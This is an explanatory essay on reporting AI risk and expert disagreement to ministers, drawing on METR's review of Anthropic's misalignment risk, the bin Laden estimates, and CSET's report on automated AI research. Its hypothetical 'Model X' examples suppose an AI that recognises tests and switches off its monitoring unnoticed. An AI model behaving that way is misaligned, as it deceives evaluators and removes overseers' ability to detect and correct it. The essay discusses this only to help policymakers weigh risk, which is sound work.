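It is also unclear where the 95% would come from. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the record of a weather forecaster whose sunny forecasts turn out wrong one time in 20, but nobody has such a record for AI safety cases. They propose asking several language models to act as a panel of experts, partly because other people could repeat the process and check the reasoning, but a repeatable answer may still be badly calibrated. Their more modest finding, that trying to put numbers on a safety case is difficult but can improve it, is easier to accept.

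Some guidance recommends using pictures instead of text where possible for executives with little technical background. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit also suggests that colours such as red, amber and green can convey confidence to people who are not analysts. But "amber" has no fixed meaning unless somebody defines it, so a colour can lose as much information about confidence as a word can.

A more basic problem, Cotra argues, is that AI companies' safety claims are still far too general and imprecise for outsiders to confirm or disprove. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", for example, nobody could tell from the words alone whether the risk had gone up by half or tenfold. If a company never states a likelihood, an official can't work one out from its claims, however carefully they are arranged.

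### One page for a minister

A minister will not read a safety case, but a one-page briefing can combine the most useful part of each format: the printed range from Budescu's experiments, the stated reason from the British confidence rating, Lohn's attention to missing evidence, and the key assumption from the safety case. If each has a fixed field, an official who leaves something out will leave a visible blank.

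The example below applies such a page to METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment risk. "Not given" marks anything that METR's headline judgement does not state, and "inference" marks something the adviser has added:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | In mid-July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. Anthropic reached this judgement, and METR agrees as a best guess. |
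| Likelihood | "Low". Numerical range: not given. Period covered by the risk: not given. |
| Confidence and reason | Rating: not given. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. |
| Key assumption | The models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR relies on this more than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. |
| What would change the view | Not given. Inference: a model that is capable enough. |
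| Evidence not seen | METR used only Anthropic's internal risk report. The minister cannot see examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. |

METR may not be to blame for the blanks. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and expected future reviews to have different terms. They lacked the deeper access that Anthropic has since promised evaluators.

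Officials can also use the blanks to decide what to ask. A minister with a 2% threshold cannot use "low", but her office can ask METR whether it would put the risk over the next year above or below 2%. If METR declines to give a number, she will know she has to choose a precaution without one. Because the judgement depends on an assumption about capability, her office can also ask whether Anthropic has trained a stronger model since July. The page therefore needs an expiry date for the judgement, particularly since Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

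An adviser should expect people to quote only one sentence of a briefing, and should write that sentence for them. For this page it could be: "METR's best guess is that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk." This fits in a press notice and keeps the judgement, the assumption and the main reason for doubt.

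No trial has tested this page on ministers. The experiments with brackets support printing a range, but this page has none. Those experiments also do not show that a minister would notice a key assumption or act on it. A fair trial would give some officials the page and others an ordinary summary of the same review, then ask both groups what the judgement depended on and which precautions they would fund.

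An official who thinks that a blank marked "not given" makes the paper look unfinished may type "under 1%" in its place. The minister would then assume that the figure came from METR, so anyone who fills in a blank should put their own name beside the number.

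## How can expert disagreement be reported so that leaders can use it?

A one-page briefing can hold one judgement, its range and its main caveat, but several experts' conflicting views are harder to fit. President Obama's advisers disagreed in this way in spring 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts of a meeting that March. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people were at about 80%, but some were as low as 40% or even 30%. The journalist Mark Bowden, who had interviewed Obama for a book, gave the lowest figure as 20% in BTPM NPR's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012).

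Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion" and said the odds were 50-50. He ordered the raid anyway, and American commandos found bin Laden there and killed him.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that Obama gave the lowest estimates too much weight. The economist John Kay disagrees, arguing in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. Obama told CBS (2011) that week that it had been "a 55/45 situation", which fits either reading, and in both cases the numbers had not helped him much.

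### What an average shows and hides

According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, a leader who has to act at once can combine several probabilities into one. If one urn has 40 red marbles out of 100 and another has 80 out of 100, somebody who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of drawing a red one. In the same way, a leader who hears 40% and 80% from two equally credible analysts should act on 60%. If the second analyst is twice as credible as the first, the figure is 67%.

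For four of the Abbottabad estimates, the average is

(40% + 60% + 80% + 95%) ÷ 4 = 69%.

This average counts the 80% estimate once, although most people reportedly held it. If seven of ten people had said 80% and the others had each given one of the other three figures, the average would be about 76%. Replacing the 40% in the original four with Bowden's 20% gives 64%, and leaving out the lowest estimate gives 78%. The lowest estimate arguably deserves less weight because it came from a **red team**, a group told to argue against the main judgement. None of these averages is close to 50%.

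Averaging works only if the experts have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by putting the chance of a war at 5%. One learns that the likely attacker is secretly importing weapons, and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises, and raises it to 40%. An analyst who knew both facts would presumably estimate more than 40%, so the average of 35% is too low.

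An average also hides whether the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the leader's threshold, and whether they disagree about something that can be checked. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to report an estimate's **responsiveness**, or how far new information might shift it within a set time. In one of their examples, the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70%. Within a month, analysts have a 35% chance of confirming that he is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. In another, the chance is also 70%, but analysts have used up every source and expect their estimate to be between 60% and 80% at the end of the month. A leader has much more reason to wait in the first case.

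Their article advises against giving leaders a range of estimates. Friedman was less strict in a 2014 WUSF radio interview, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*. He suggested telling the president that the chance was 65%, that personal estimates ran from 40% to 95%, and that analysts were unlikely to learn much more. The interviewer objected that a president would immediately ask who had given the low figure. Friedman replied that the president should ask. His suggestion in the interview is better for a minister than the article's advice, because she can act on the 65% and still find out what the dispute is about.

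### How people react to experts who disagree

Officials may worry that a minister who sees experts disagree will stop trusting them. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) offers some evidence for this. In three studies, people generally preferred two sources who agreed on a vague message to two equally believable sources who contradicted each other, even when both pairs conveyed the same amount of information. They also found the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect that a source is untrustworthy, and forces them to disagree with somebody.

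People strongly preferred vague sources to conflicting ones when the possible outcome was good. When it was bad, they split almost evenly, but they still found the conflicting sources less credible. A minister reading about alignment risk may therefore not mind the disagreement, but may think less of the experts.

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers what they would charge to cover 1,000 homes, with a claim of $100,000 for each damaged home. Two modelling firms either both put the probability of damage at 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%.

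On average, the insurers would have charged 25% to 30% more for one-year cover when the probability was uncertain. Averaging could explain much of this, since the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, a quarter more than 1%. But averaging cannot explain why the kind of uncertainty mattered. When the firms disagreed, the insurers would have charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes than when the firms gave the same range, but 8.3% less for house fires.

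The more recent paper *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2025) suggests that whether people avoid conflicting information more than vague information depends largely on whether they can compare the two. Participants in its experiment treated conflicting and vague gambles alike when weighing either against a smaller, certain reward. When they had to choose between a conflicting gamble and an otherwise identical vague one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one.

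A minister usually sees only one version of a briefing, so she may mind a stated disagreement less than Smithson's participants did. The official who drafts it can compare a version that states the disagreement with a vaguer one, and may choose the vaguer one because it is more comfortable to read. SAGE did something similar when it turned a modeller's dissent into lower confidence in a shared conclusion.

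Baillon et al. (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources who express certainty. If one camp says "10%" and the other "somewhere between 5% and 60%", a minister may side with the first because it sounds surer. An adviser can reduce this effect by asking both camps for a best estimate and a range. The adviser should also explain why the camps differ, so that the minister is less likely to attribute the disagreement to incompetence. None of these experiments involved ministers or AI, so this advice is a reasonable inference, but nobody has shown that it works in a briefing.

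### Four ways to record a dissent

An adviser could report the dispute about Model X in any of these ways:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named minority view | "The team says 10%. The reviewer who ran the monitoring tests says 40%." | The minister may not know how much weight to give the reviewer |
| Range with reasons | "10% if the model behaves in use as it did in tests, 40% if it recognised the tests" | It does not show how many experts hold each view |
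| Red team | "A team told to challenge the estimate found two ways the model could switch off its monitoring unnoticed" | The team's own figure may not be what its members believe |
| Disputed assumption | "The experts disagree about whether the model recognised the tests" | It gives no probability |

A named minority view, like the State Department's dissent on Iraq, tells the minister whom to telephone.

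A red team is useful for its arguments. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that a red team will sometimes be more accurate than everyone else, but they would give its estimate less weight because its instructions slant it. The CIA's red team slanted its figure downwards, but a team told to challenge a reassuring assessment of an AI model would slant its figure upwards. The minister should therefore adjust that figure downwards.

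Stating the assumption that experts dispute can reveal disagreements that their estimates don't show. Two reviewers might both say that Model X has a 20% chance of switching off its monitoring, one because she believes the model recognises tests and the other because he believes the monitoring software is easy to disable. They would recommend different precautions, but a minister who saw only the numbers would think they agreed.

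### A worked case: AI that does AI research

In July 2025 CSET brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a day and a half to discuss how far AI could automate AI research. Some participants worked for leading AI companies. Toner, Beers and colleagues reported the results in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026.

The participants agreed that the leading companies were already using AI to speed up their research and would probably use it more. They also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, was possible and that governments should start preparing. They disagreed widely about how likely such an explosion was.

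The report describes four ways automation might proceed. In an "explosion", AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement helps produce the next. In a "fizzle", AI also does more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to sustain the acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the tasks that AI can't do limit the whole process. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times faster. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

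These possibilities rest on assumptions that somebody could investigate:

| Disputed assumption | What follows if it is true | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Some research tasks will stay hard to automate | People limit the pace | How well AI handles "messy" tasks with unclear goals; which tasks companies delegate to it |
| Automation creates new work for people | People remain central | Whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of task |
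| Each improvement is large enough to produce the next | Progress keeps accelerating | How quickly training methods improve |
| Skill at AI research carries over to other fields | Effects outside the companies follow quickly | How much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task; how useful training in simulation is |

A minister could learn more from this table than from an average of the participants' probabilities, because each row suggests a question to ask an AI company. The companies hold most of the answers, and Toner and colleagues describe the information the companies publish as patchy. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that AI companies share such information publicly and that Congress legislate for more transparency.

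More evidence may not end the dispute, since each camp can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. In 2025 AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software that somebody would soon fix. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before can also be interpreted in two ways. It could be the start of an explosion, but by Amdahl's law the pace would also double if AI did half the work almost instantly and people still did the other half.

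An adviser can ask each camp in advance what result, by what date, would change its estimate, and by how much. The adviser can then report the answers separately for each camp, as a measure of what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness. If a camp can't name any such result, the minister knows that waiting for evidence will not settle the disagreement.

The CSET report does not include probabilities or the number of participants who held each view, so a minister would need a second source to decide how much to spend.

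### Weight and placement

Recording dissent has risks. A minister who does not want to act can quote the dissenter, a fringe opinion can look as respectable as the main one, and the dissenter may suffer for speaking up.

Disagreement is less likely to lead to inaction when the briefing identifies which decisions it affects. CSET's participants disagreed about the likelihood of an explosion but supported preparing for one, so a briefing should not present their dispute as a reason to do nothing. Open disagreement also didn't stop Obama from going ahead with the mission, which Vice President Joe Biden had advised against. Obama told CBS that his advisers' doubts had been "invaluable" because they made the plan sharper. However, he said this days after the mission succeeded, and might have described the same doubts differently if it had failed.

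To keep a fringe view in proportion, an adviser can follow a rule that covers both placement and weight: **put a dissent beside the main judgement if believing it would change the decision, and say how credible it would have to be to do so.**

Take again the minister who would buy a second monitoring system for Model X if the risk were above 20%, with four reviewers at 10% and one at 40%. If she gives the dissenter a weight of one-third and the others two-thirds, the combined risk is

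⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% = 20%.

The adviser can therefore write, "The main estimate is 10%, which is too low to justify a second system. One of five reviewers says 40%. You should buy the system if you give that reviewer's view a weight of more than one-third."

If the minister weighted all five reviewers equally, the combined risk would be 16% and she would not buy. But if the dissenter was the only reviewer who had read the model's training records, the minister might reasonably give that view half the weight, which would raise the risk to 25%. If the dissenter had neither relevant expertise nor new evidence, the minister might give that view almost no weight. If the minister's threshold were only 5%, the dissent would not change her decision and could go in an annex.

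Simple averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the dissenter said 90% instead of 40%, the average of the five would rise to 26% and the minister would buy. Friedman and Zeckhauser admit that no process can remove this incentive. They suggest that one member of the team act as a "synthesizer", who judges how plausible each estimate is instead of adding their own. That gives the synthesizer a lot of influence, which is a good reason to show the minister the weight at which her decision would change.

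Experiments support the rule's advice on placement, because numbers in the sentence worked better than a separate table. Its advice on weighting rests on decision theory, and no comparable experiment has tested it. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that any method of judging experts' credibility will be subjective and contentious.

Dissenters may need anonymity to protect them, at least at first. Anonymous ratings, like those in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, reduce the pressure to conform or defer to senior people, and repeated rounds let people correct answers based on a misunderstood definition. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be genuine. The briefing can then attribute it to an office or a type of expertise, and the adviser can ask whether the dissenter is willing to speak to the minister.

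Employees of AI companies take a larger risk by speaking up. Toner and colleagues point out that most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who sees something dangerous but legal may stay silent. A recent California law, SB 53, includes protections designed for people who work at the leading AI developers.

### A standing body for consensus

A permanent scientific body could do some of this work before a minister needs it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. He considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis of the evidence, but argues that building consensus among scientists is a separate task, which its writers lack the capacity for. He thinks the international AI summits are too political to do it.

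Bommasani takes the IPCC as his model because its authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting, and can describe competing interpretations when they can't agree. This overstates what policymakers receive, because the IPCC's separate ratings of evidence and agreement have nearly disappeared from some of its summaries. A new body would have to keep its record of disagreement in its summaries as well as its full reports.

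NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has an interest in the outcome. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this conflict much as it already manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. When he wrote the proposal, the United Nations had not yet formed its scientific panel on AI, and he considered the panel's function unclear. He also warns that parallel efforts to build consensus can fragment it, which is now an argument for NeurIPS and the panel to divide the work.

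NeurIPS could add to what CSET's workshop did by asking thousands of researchers which of the disputed assumptions they accept and what evidence would change their minds. A minister would then know roughly how many experts shared a dissenting view, and could ask her advisers how much those experts knew about the question.
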